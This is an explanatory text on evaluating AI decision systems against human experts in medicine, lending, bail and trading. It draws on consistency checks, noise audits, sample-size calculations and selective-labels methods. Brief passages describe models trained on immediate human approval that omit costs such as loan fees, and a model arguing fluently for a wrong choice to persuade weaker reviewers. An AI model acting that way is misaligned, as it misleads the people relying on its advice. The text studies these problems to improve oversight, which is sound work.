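Twenty-five physician experts had helped develop the cases and their scoring guide for an earlier study. The physicians' scores also came from that study, while two members of the new team scored o1-preview's answers. So no one graded the human and AI answers side by side without knowing which was which. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. One possible reason is that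 if a scoring guide awards points for each correct item, a model that lists everything can outscore a busy physician who writes down only the main steps.

Even a fair score would measure agreement with experts, not what happens to patients. Nobody carried out these plans. A plan can get full marks and still fail because a test comes too late, the patient refuses treatment or the experts' preferred treatment doesn't work. David Reich, a hospital executive who was not involved in the study, similarly says in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* that reaching a tricky diagnosis doesn't necessarily reflect how things turn out in real care.

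#### Good explanations and dangerous omissions

Another experiment in the paper, with 20 teaching cases, shows how the choice of score affects the comparison. Graders scored how well each response documented clinical reasoning on a ten-point scale. The model o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. For 18 of those cases, the researchers also had a list of diagnoses too dangerous to miss. At triage, o1-preview typically named 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the physicians did. With so few cases, though, the researchers could have missed a real difference.

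All these figures come from old systems. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it. Newer models may well score higher, but the problems with the grading would remain.

### Contradictions that need no answer key

Sometimes a reviewer can prove that a decider made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed a general way to do this. The tester finds questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way, puts each one to the system separately, and checks whether the system's answers fit together too. Write f for the system, R for the relation between the questions and S for the relation that must then hold between the answers:

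R(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If R holds and S fails, at least one answer is wrong.

Suppose an AI system gives these answers about a loan applicant:

- Chance of default: 10%
- Chance of losing their job during the loan: 20%
- Chance of default if they lose their job: 60%

The last two answers imply a 12% chance (0.20 × 0.60) that the applicant loses their job and defaults. That can't be higher than the chance of defaulting for any reason, which the system put at 10%, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong, though the reviewer can't tell which. The error could change the decision. If the two answers about job loss are right, and 10% of people who keep their jobs also default, the total chance of default is 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 20%, which is exactly the bank's cut-off.

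Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on forecasting questions. An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 100%. Rewording a question should not change the answer. Some forecasts can only move in one direction over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest. Finally, the answers should obey Bayes' rule, which connects the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A:

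P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Fluri and colleagues measured how badly answers break this rule by taking the square root of the gap between the two sides. Suppose the bank's system also estimated that half of defaulters would have lost their jobs. One side would be 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 and the other 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. The square root of the gap is 0.26, which is above the 0.2 threshold they used for a strong violation.

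| Share of tests with a strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are now far out of date, so we can infer little about current systems from the rates. When the researchers asked the same question four times, they found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

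The method also works for bail, where nobody can check a prediction about a defendant who stays in jail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions that made each record clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, also failed such tests. It sometimes gave very different evaluations before and after the only legal move, although a forced move can't change who should win.

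Reviewers can also measure a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a system gives a loan a 20% chance of default and a 70% chance of repayment, and sells a bet on each outcome that pays $1, priced at $0.20 and $0.70. Anyone who bought both bets would spend $0.90 and collect $1 whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind, called arbitrage, to measure contradictions between forecasts. It calculates the profit with a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises a forecaster more the lower the probability it gave to what happened. The paper also describes a procedure that adjusts a system's forecasts to remove the contradictions.

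But a system can remove a contradiction without knowing anything more about the borrower. Changing the two answers to 25% and 75% makes them consistent, even if the true chance of default is 40%. A system that gave everyone a 10% chance of default could pass all these checks and still be useless for choosing between applicants. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing the checks doesn't prove that a system is right.

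Fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily fix others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A bank of checks should therefore include some that the developer has not seen.

### Judging the same case twice

Human deciders also contradict themselves and each other. A noise audit measures this by having several people judge the same cases independently, or by having one person judge the same case again later. Kahneman and two co-authors, who proposed such audits, define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. At an insurance company, they found that the premiums different underwriters set for the same invented customers typically differed by 55%, about five times what most underwriters and executives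 expected.

Suppose two of the bank's officers independently judge the same 500 applications and disagree on 100. If the bank has fixed its loss ratio and both officers see the same file, only one of them can be right in each of those 100 cases. They have therefore made at least 100 errors in 1,000 judgments, an average error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because the officers may both be wrong on some of the other 400 applications.

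The audit also provides a baseline for the disagreement between human and machine. In the lending example, the officer and the AI system disagreed on 20% of applications. If two officers also disagree on 20%, the AI system differs from the officer no more often than another officer would. Some of the 2,000 disagreements might then depend on which officer read the file.

The remedy for noise depends on its cause. If one officer is stricter than another with everybody, a shared cut-off could correct the difference. If two officers are equally strict overall but disagree about which applicants are risky, they need to compare their reasons. An officer may also judge the same file differently on different days. To measure that, the bank has to wait long enough and change the names before showing the officer the file again, so that the officer doesn't remember the earlier answer.

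An AI system will often do well in such an audit. A fixed formula like the Public Safety Assessment, the bail formula used in Dane County, gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts. A language model's answers can vary, but the bank can ask several times and take the average. This consistency is an advantage, since noise causes errors. But a system that consistently overestimates the risk of lending to builders will wrongly refuse them every time, and a noise audit can't detect that.

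### When the reviewer knows less than the decider

Expert review works best when the reviewers are at least as good as the decider. An AI system that decides better than loan officers will sometimes rely on patterns they don't recognise, and officers reviewing its reasons may mark those patterns as mistakes. They may also favour the human officer because that officer reasons as they do. Fluri and colleagues developed consistency checks partly to address this problem. People can spot a contradiction even in the work of a system that is better than they are.

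Weaker reviewers are also easier to persuade. In the forecasting tournament, the reasons that changed the most minds came from the least accurate group. A language model can argue fluently for either choice. The bank could take cases with a known answer, ask the model to argue for both choices, and check whether reviewers find the argument for the wrong choice just as convincing.

Reviewers can also change an application to test whether the AI system's stated reasons are what produced its choice. If the stated reason for refusing the builder is his irregular income, they can run the same application with a steady income. If the system still refuses him, irregular income was at least not the whole reason. Reviewers should also change things that ought to make no difference. Fluri and colleagues did this with a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. They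 reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, and the rewording reversed the prediction in half of the cases where the model had predicted no violation. An explanation of those predictions based only on the facts of the case would have missed the effect of the wording.

A gap in knowledge between reviewer and decider also causes problems when developers use people's approval to train the system. They often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People usually give those ratings at once, before they experience the consequences. A borrower may be delighted with an AI adviser that recommends a cheap loan, then change their mind after discovering a fee that the adviser never mentioned.

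In *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, Liang and colleagues showed evaluators simulated consequences of the advice before asking them to rate it. Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, models trained on these ratings gave more useful advice than models trained on immediate approval, and users remained highly satisfied.

This is consistent with the advice to hide outcomes from reviewers, because loan reviewers have the whole file. A customer who depends on an adviser knows less than the adviser does, and the consequences can reveal what the adviser left out. A simulation can also show a range of possible futures, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't dominate the rating. But Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages. A five-year loan is such a process, and simulating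 it would require a good estimate of how likely the borrower is to default, which is what the officer and the AI system disagreed about.

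## How many outcomes it takes to tell skill from luck

One loan to the builder can't show whether his chance of default was 15% or 25%, because he will either repay or default. The bank needs the results of many similar loans to tell the two estimates apart. The number of loans depends mainly on how small a difference the bank wants to detect, and for realistic differences it is often in the thousands.

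### What one result is worth

Suppose good deciders succeed in 60% of their decisions and bad ones in 40%, and a bank wants to know which kind it has. A success is 1.5 times as likely from a good decider (0.60 / 0.40), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the decider is good by 1.5. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, which exactly cancels one success. After s successes and f failures:

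odds that the decider is good = starting odds × 1.5^(s − f)

From even odds, a single success raises the probability that the decider is good from 50% to only 60%. To reach odds of 20 to 1, successes must outnumber failures by about 7.4. A good decider succeeds 60% of the time and fails 40% of the time, so this lead grows by an average of 0.2 per decision and takes about 7.4 / 0.2 = 37 independent decisions to reach 7.4. If the bank starts out believing that the odds are 10 to 1 against the decider being good, the average rises to about 65. The actual averages are slightly higher because the lead has to be a whole number. From even odds, for example, the lead must reach eight, which takes 40 decisions on average.

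Successes and failures don't always provide equally strong evidence. Suppose a bank doesn't know whether the borrowers an AI system approves have a 5% or a 10% chance of default. One default doubles the odds that the true figure is 10%. One repayment multiplies those odds by 0.90 / 0.95, so it takes about 13 repayments to cancel one default.

### Two deciders of nearly equal skill

A gap of 20 percentage points is very large. Suppose instead that the AI system succeeds 60% of the time and the human officer 55%. If a bank compared them after 20 decisions each and chose whichever had more successes, it would wrongly choose the officer about 32% of the time. The two would be tied about 12% of the time.

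To plan a fair test, statisticians usually fix two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means that if the deciders were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the gap is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, the number of independent decisions needed from each decider is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

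The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 60% against 55%, n is 7.85 × (0.2400 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,530. The gap is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples n.

| True success rates | Decisions needed from each decider |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 |
| 60% and 59% | 37,800 |

A test that is too small also exaggerates any gap it detects. With 100 decisions each, it would miss a real gap of 5 points about nine times in ten. The observed gap would have to be at least about 14 points for the test to detect it, nearly three times the true gap.

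In the lending example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants whom only the human approved defaulted. If those loans were independent, the true default rate for such applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 17.5% to 22.5%. With a loss ratio of 4, the expected result of lending to another 1,000 of them could then be anything from a profit of 125,000 to a loss of 125,000. Suppose the bank could also see results for the 1,000 applicants whom only the AI system approved. If their true default rate were 15%, against 20% for the human's group, the bank would need about 900 loans in each group to detect the difference, so it would have just enough. If their true rate were 18%, it would need about 6,000 in each. Both figures count only applicants on whom the human and the AI system disagreed.

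### Picking the winner

A trading contest in late 2025 shows how little a short record can prove. The research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human help. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that after 17 days Qwen was up 22.3%, DeepSeek had also made a profit, and the other four had lost money. GPT-5 came last, with a loss of roughly 60%. ForkLog (2025) reports that a version of Grok won the next round, which lasted two weeks, and that GPT-5.1 came second. GPT-5.1 was a newer model than GPT-5, so part of the better result may be real improvement.

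The standings during the contest were even less reliable than the final ones. Around 27 October, both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025) compared them with a simulated trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, and the random trader did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. But the contest had six entrants, and if six random traders had made independent bets, at least one would have done that well about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Qwen and DeepSeek then lost most of their gains. Nof1, the organiser, had warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck and that the contest was too short and too small to identify the best trader.

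The same thing happens when a bank tests several AI systems and keeps the best. Suppose it tests ten, all with a true success rate of 60%, on 100 decisions each. The winner will score about 67.5% on average, but its success rate will fall back to about 60% once the bank starts using it. With 1,000 decisions each, the winner's average score would be about 62.4%.

New results correct the exaggeration, if they come quickly. LMArena runs a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, and critics argued that developers could gain by testing many versions before release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of wins against an equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. LMArena adds that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The company has an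 interest in reporting a small gain, but its reasoning is right. A lender would have to wait five years for new loan results to make the same correction.

### How much of a good record is skill

Mutual funds provide a much longer record. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 actively managed US funds from 1984 to 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, the average return it earned beyond a comparable mix of passive investments. They then asked how widely these estimates would spread if every manager had just enough skill to cover the fund's costs.

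To find out, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that its true alpha became zero. They then drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and re-estimated every fund's alpha from those months. They did this 10,000 times, each time using the same months for every fund, which preserved the effect of market events that hit many funds together.

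About 30% of the real funds had a positive alpha after costs, but Fama and French concluded that most of these were lucky. Funds near the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year during their time in the sample. But simulated funds at that rank, which had only enough skill to cover their costs, did better in about nine runs out of ten. Only the top 3% of real funds did about as well as simulated funds of the same rank. Some of their managers were probably good, but nobody could distinguish them from bad managers who had been very lucky. Fama and French expected a portfolio of these past winners to do no better than cheap index funds.

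Before costs, they did find skill, both good and bad. The results fitted a world in which true alphas had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The average standard error of a fund's estimated alpha, meaning how far luck typically moved it, was 3.4% a year. These two numbers give an estimate of how much of a good record will last:

lasting share = 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) = 0.12

A typical fund that beat its benchmark by 5% a year before costs would therefore have an expected true alpha of about 0.6%. This fall from an extreme record towards the average is called regression to the mean. It can happen without the manager getting worse, because part of the record was luck. Funds in the sample had 112 months of data on average, so even over about nine years, skill accounted for only a small share of a typical fund's record.

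Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, checked Fama and French's test on simulated data in which they knew which funds were skilled. The test often missed skilled funds because it handled those with short histories badly. A rival method found skill where there was none. With corrections, the evidence for skilled funds fell between the two methods' results. A bank comparing its officer with its AI system could make either mistake. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that they are equal, unless the test had enough power to find one.

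### When the best record is a bad sign

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. This goes further than regression to the mean, which shrinks the top performer's expected lead but still leaves them as the best guess. Denrell and Liu used mathematical models in which both skill and luck affected each agent's results. In one model luck was random noise, and in the other early success made later success more likely. Whether the top performer is still the best guess depends on whether skill alone could produce an extreme result or whether it would also take luck.

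An invented case shows how this can happen. Half of the lending systems on the market are cautious and half are reckless. The cautious ones earn 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The reckless ones earn 2%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, a buyer who sees only one year's return should expect the following:

| Return this year | Chance that the system is reckless | Expected return in future |
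|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 4.3% |
| 8% | 38% | 3.8% |
| 12% | 97% | 2.1% |

A cautious system almost never earns 12%, so that return mostly shows that the system takes big risks. The system that earned 5% is the better choice. In Nof1's contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at one point held a bitcoin position worth more than five times its whole account. With positions that large, the final ranking partly reflects which systems took big risks that happened to pay off.

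The average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe a simple model of this in *When More Selection is Worse*. A bank that keeps dropping whichever system did worst can't assume that each round leaves it with better systems.

### Why a thousand decisions may count as ninety-one

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on six weeks of live trading by AI models. Qwen, which had won Nof1's first contest, came first again with a return of nearly 10%. DeepSeek, the only other model to profit in that contest, lost 15.1% and came last. DeepSeek made more than 1,000 trades, but they are weaker evidence about its skill than that number suggests, because they all took place in the same markets over the same six weeks.

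The formulas so far assume that each result is independent of the others, which can be badly wrong. Claude reviewed its bitcoin position 443 times in under 16 hours and decided to hold each time. The profit came from a single bet, so the 443 decisions provide only one independent result.

Loans to different people are more independent than that, but they share an economy. If every pair of results has the same correlation r, then n decisions contain as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

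effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 decisions and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number of independent decisions is 1,000 / 10.99, or about 91. Making more decisions under the same conditions hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / r, which is 100 here. Even 10,000 decisions would count as only about 99.

A correlation of 0.01 is not unusual for loans. If 20% of borrowers default on average, a correlation of this size means that the default rate typically differs from 20% by about 4 points, depending on the economy. A bank's data from one five-year period reflects only one economy, so in the lending example the plausible range for the human's 20% default rate would widen from 17.5–22.5% to about 12–28%.

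Comparing the officer and the AI system over the same period removes part of this problem. If a recession adds 4 points to both default rates, the gap between them stays the same. A shock distorts the comparison only if it affects the two groups of borrowers differently. If the AI system approves more builders and construction collapses, its default rate will rise more than the officer's, and the bank may mistake one bad year in construction for poor judgment. In a good year for construction, the bank could make the opposite mistake.

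A test on the Chinese stock market shows how much of a good result shared market conditions can explain. Klement on Investing's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a study by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that ran ten AI models on past market data from the start of 2024. Five of them beat the market index, and the best earned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index. The researchers then removed the part of each return that came from holding broad types of stock that had done well. After that, only one model still showed any skill at picking individual stocks, and its gain was 0.2%.

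Using one AI system for every case also links the results. Twenty loan officers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a single system that misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants does so every time. The test still works if its cases are a random sample of those the system will face later, because self-employed applicants then make up about the same share of both. But if few of this year's applicants are self-employed and many of next year's are, even a thousand good results this year are poor evidence of how the system will do next year.

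The bank can get more information from the same number of loans by spreading them over different conditions. Suppose it made 1,000 loans, 200 in each of five regions with unrelated economies. With a correlation of 0.01 within each region, those loans would count as about 334 independent ones instead of 91. Real regions share interest rates and national recessions, so the actual gain would be smaller.

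### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Some decision rules earn a little almost every time and occasionally lose a great deal. Suppose a rule has a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 unit on each decision and a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000. It loses about 1 unit per decision on average, yet it has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through its first 1,000 decisions without a large loss. A safe rule would be certain to produce the same clean record, so the record multiplies the odds in favour of the safe rule by only 1 / 0.37, or 2.7.

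After n independent decisions without a disaster, the disaster rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n, because at higher rates a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. A thousand clean decisions are therefore compatible with a disaster rate of 1 in 333, and it would take about 3,000 to make a rate above 1 in 1,000 implausible. How reassuring that is depends on how much harm a disaster would do.

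Correlation makes it much harder to tell skill from luck, because the worst losses tend to arrive together. A recession can cause thousands of defaults in the same year. If a recession has a 10% chance of starting in any year, about 59% of five-year periods will have no new recession (0.9⁵), and loans made and repaid within such a period don't show how the system performs in a downturn. Fraud can have a similar effect. If a false document fools the bank's only AI system, it will work on every application until someone notices, whereas a document that fools one loan officer still has to get past the others.

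## Comparing deciders on past records when only the human's choices have outcomes

Instead of waiting five years for results, a bank can test its AI system on old loans. It gives the system each application as it stood on the day of the decision, then compares the system's choices with the known outcomes. This is called a backtest if the decider can't see the outcomes. A backtest removes the delay, and a bank with many old loans can also reduce the effect of luck. But the records contain outcomes only for applicants whom a human approved, a problem called selective labels.

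### What the records settle without any assumption

In the lending example, the human and the AI system each approve 6,000 applicants. The human's loans led to 600 defaults. The AI system's choices include 400 known defaults, plus between 0 and 1,000 more among the applicants the human refused.

| Defaults among the 1,000 whom only the AI system would approve | AI system's defaults in 6,000 loans | AI system's default rate |
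|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 6.7% |
| 120 | 520 | 8.7% |
| 200 | 600 | 10.0% |
| 250 | 650 | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 23.3% |

Statisticians call the lowest and highest possible values bounds, and here they are 6.7% and 23.3%. The human's 10% falls between them, so the AI system is the better decider if fewer than 200 of the 1,000 would have defaulted, and worse if more than 200 would. With the earlier money figures, the human's loans earned 3.0 million, while the AI system's could have produced anything from a loss of 1.0 million to a profit of 4.0 million. With ten times as many applications in the same proportions, the bounds would still be 6.7% and 23.3%.

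Past records can still show whether the bank would have done better by keeping its officer and using the AI system only to veto approvals. The officer made every loan that a veto could cancel, so the bank knows how each one turned out. The records can't test whether the system should approve applicants the officer rejected, because those applicants never received loans. Vetoing all 1,000 loans that the officer approved and the system would have rejected would have made no difference to the bank's profit, because it broke even on them. But if the system had vetoed only the 300 it rated riskiest, and 105 of those had defaulted, the bank would have been 225,000 better off.

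Past records can also sometimes show which of two AI systems decides better. If both would approve the same 1,000 applicants whose outcomes are unknown, those outcomes affect both systems equally, and the systems differ only on loans with known outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves a more general result about accuracy and fairness for two groups of people, with fairness measured by the difference in their approval rates. In some cases, the data show that an existing algorithm could be improved whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The paper then constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, regardless of those outcomes. The paper is a draft, and its software and applications to real data are still in progress. It also covers only rules that use recorded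 facts, so its result can't be used to compare an AI system with a loan officer who meets the applicants.

### Borrowing results from similar applicants

One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to use those of similar applicants whom the human approved, which statisticians call imputation. If approved applicants whose files closely resemble those of the missing 1,000 defaulted 12% of the time, the bank would count 120 defaults among the 1,000, put the AI system's default rate at 8.7%, and conclude that the system decides better than the human.

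Now suppose the officer met every applicant. Among 2,000 applicants with files like these, half could explain a gap in their income. The officer approved them, and 12% defaulted. The officer refused the other half, 25% of whom would have defaulted. Nobody wrote the conversations down, so the two halves look identical in the data. The true number of missing defaults is 250, not 120, and the AI system's default rate is 10.8%, which is worse than the officer's.

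*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) puts the mistake in symbols. Let X stand for the recorded facts, Y = 1 for a default and D = 1 for an approval. A model trained on past loans estimates

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

This is the chance of default among applicants with those facts whom a human approved. The bank needs P(Y = 1 | X), the chance among all applicants with those facts. The two are equal only if approval is unrelated to default among applicants with the same recorded facts. Economists call this assumption selection on observables. In practice, it means that the officer learned nothing useful from the meetings. Assuming this nearly settles the comparison in the AI system's favor, because the officer's main possible advantage is seeing things that the file omits.

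The bank can calculate how much useful information the officer must have seen to change the result, instead of assuming the officer saw none. In the example, the AI system is better unless the refused applicants would have defaulted more than about 1.67 times as often as the approved ones who resemble them (200 / 120). If the bank is confident that the true ratio is between 1 and 1.5, it can conclude that there were 120 to 180 missing defaults and that the AI system is better. If the ratio could be as high as 2, there could have been 240 missing defaults, and the bank can't tell which is better. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops estimators for bounds on an algorithm's performance when past deciders may have acted on facts missing from the data. Using these estimators requires the bank to state its assumption explicitly, but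 it still has to justify that assumption with evidence from outside the loan records.

### Counting some loans more than once

A bank can also let each known result stand for several missing ones. Suppose officers approved 200 of 1,000 self-employed applicants with similar files, and 30 of the 200 defaulted. Each approved applicant then counts as five, which gives an estimate of 150 defaults if the bank had approved all 1,000. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, because it uses results from one policy, or decision rule, to estimate how another would do. Write e(x) for the chance that an applicant with recorded facts x got a loan, and y for 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of defaults under the AI system's rule is

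Σ y / e(x)

where the sum runs over the loans that both the human and the AI system approve.

Reweighting and imputation give the same answer for groups as simple as this one. When the files contain many different facts, imputation needs a model of who defaults, while reweighting needs a model of whom the officers approve. Liu and colleagues explain that reweighting still assumes that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts. So it fails in the same way as imputation if the officer learned something useful in the meetings.

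Reweighting also needs overlap, which means that every kind of applicant had some real chance of approval. If officers had approved only 2 of the 1,000, each would count as 500 people, and a single default would change the estimate by 500. If they had approved none, there would be no outcomes to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that overlap is an unreasonable assumption where experts decide, because they tend to agree about some cases. If they all refuse a certain kind of applicant, the records contain no outcomes for that kind.

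Reweighting is more reliable when a computer made the old decisions partly at random and logged the probability of each choice. Loan officers' files rarely contain such probabilities.

### Using the most lenient officer

Different officers approve different shares of applicants, so a person whom a strict officer refused might have got a loan from a lenient one. If chance decides who handles which application, each officer's applicants will be alike on average, including in ways that the files don't record. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to develop a method called contraction:

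1. Find the officer who approves the largest share of applicants.
2. Have the AI system rank the loans that this officer approved by risk.
3. Cancel the riskiest loans until the approval rate matches a stricter officer's.
4. Compare the defaults among the remaining loans with the stricter officer's defaults.

Suppose a lenient officer and a strict one each get 500 loan applications at random. The lenient officer approves 450 loans, of which 60 default. The strict officer approves 300, of which 30 default. The bank knows the outcome of every approved loan. The AI system then cancels the 150 of the lenient officer's loans that it rates riskiest, including 45 of the 60 that defaulted. That leaves 300 loans with 15 defaults, a rate of 5%, compared with the strict officer's 10%.

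The calculation tests a lenient officer with the AI system as a second check. Working alone, the AI system might have approved some of the 50 people the lenient officer refused. If it had approved all 50 and they had all defaulted, it could have had as many as 65 defaults in 300 loans. If the lenient officer had refused only 5 people, those 5 could have added at most 5 defaults. Contraction therefore works best when one decider approves nearly everyone and handles many cases. It also depends on applications being assigned to officers at random. If the bank sends its easiest applications to the lenient officer, the AI system will look better than it is.

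### Bail in New York City

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. They had records of 758,027 defendants about whom New York City judges made a bail decision between 2008 and 2013. After setting aside 203,338 for a final check, they trained a model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. The model combined many small decision trees and used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It predicted whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law lets a bail judge consider.

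Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and thought jail too harsh. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges. Cases went to whichever judge was working in the courtroom that day, so the judges' defendants were similar on average. If stricter judges ranked defendants as the model did, they would jail everyone the lenient judges would jail, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judges would release.

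Stricter judges did not jail the riskiest defendants first. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra jailings from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of them came from that group. Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. Jailing by predicted risk would have achieved the same fall by jailing only 6.3 points more defendants, or a fall of 32.9% by jailing the full 13.0 points more. As with the bank's veto, the extra people jailed in this comparison are all people whom a lenient judge had released, so there is no need to guess what jailed defendants would have done.

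Replacing the judges' decisions altogether requires guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the model would release some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. Under these estimates, the model would have produced about 25% fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, or about 42% fewer people in jail with the same number of failures to appear. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties, where the outcome also included new arrests, the reductions were 18.8% and 24.5%.

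These headline figures rest on a stronger assumption than the comparison of strict and lenient judges does. Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have seen. They also trained a second model to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts. If judges made good use of what they saw in court, they should have done better than this model, but it did much better than they did. On average, judges' departures from their usual patterns seem to have been mostly noise.

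An average across judges can hide those who do see something useful. In a later study of New York City judges, Ashesh Rambachan makes a more cautious claim, estimating that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

The New York judges saw a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the study compared an algorithm with judges who already had some advice. Logistic regression, a simpler and much older statistical method, also did better than the judges, though the more complex model's gain was 25% larger.

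### Aims the algorithm was not scored on

An AI system can win on the recorded outcome because the human also had another goal. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. Suppose the bank has told its officers to favour people starting a first business, even at a 25% chance of default. An officer who follows that instruction will have more defaults than an AI system that ignores it. The officer will then look like a poor judge of risk on a backtest that counts only defaults.

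Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the model in the bail study reduced failures to appear by jailing more people from minorities, or by releasing people who went on to commit violent crimes. They found that the model could lower the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail while still reducing both jailing and failures to appear, and that every category of crime fell, including the most violent.

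Bail suits this comparison partly because the law gives judges so few aims. In sentencing, a judge may also consider deterrence, retribution and the offender's remorse, which the data don't measure, so a model that predicts reoffending better than a judge wouldn't necessarily pass better sentences. Lending lies between the two. A bank can include the size of each loan and the interest it earned in the score, but it may struggle to measure what it gains by keeping a family's business for thirty years. Before running the comparison, the bank should ask its loan officers what they were trying to achieve and check how much of that the records contain.

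### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many organisations let a person see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether this helps, using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based formula scored each defendant separately on the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing court, and recommended jail only for those with the highest arrest score. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

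A judge may overrule the formula because she thinks its score for a defendant is wrong, or because she wants to release more people in general. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the second reason by comparing each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked what share of the 85% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. If the judge's overrides added nothing beyond a different cut-off, that share would match the share among the defendants she released.

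The formula would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so part of its record was missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges within each shift. For each cut-off score, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge had released. They then drew a straight line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the share of people below the cut-off who would have offended or missed court if all of them had been released. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often had to extend only a little beyond the data.

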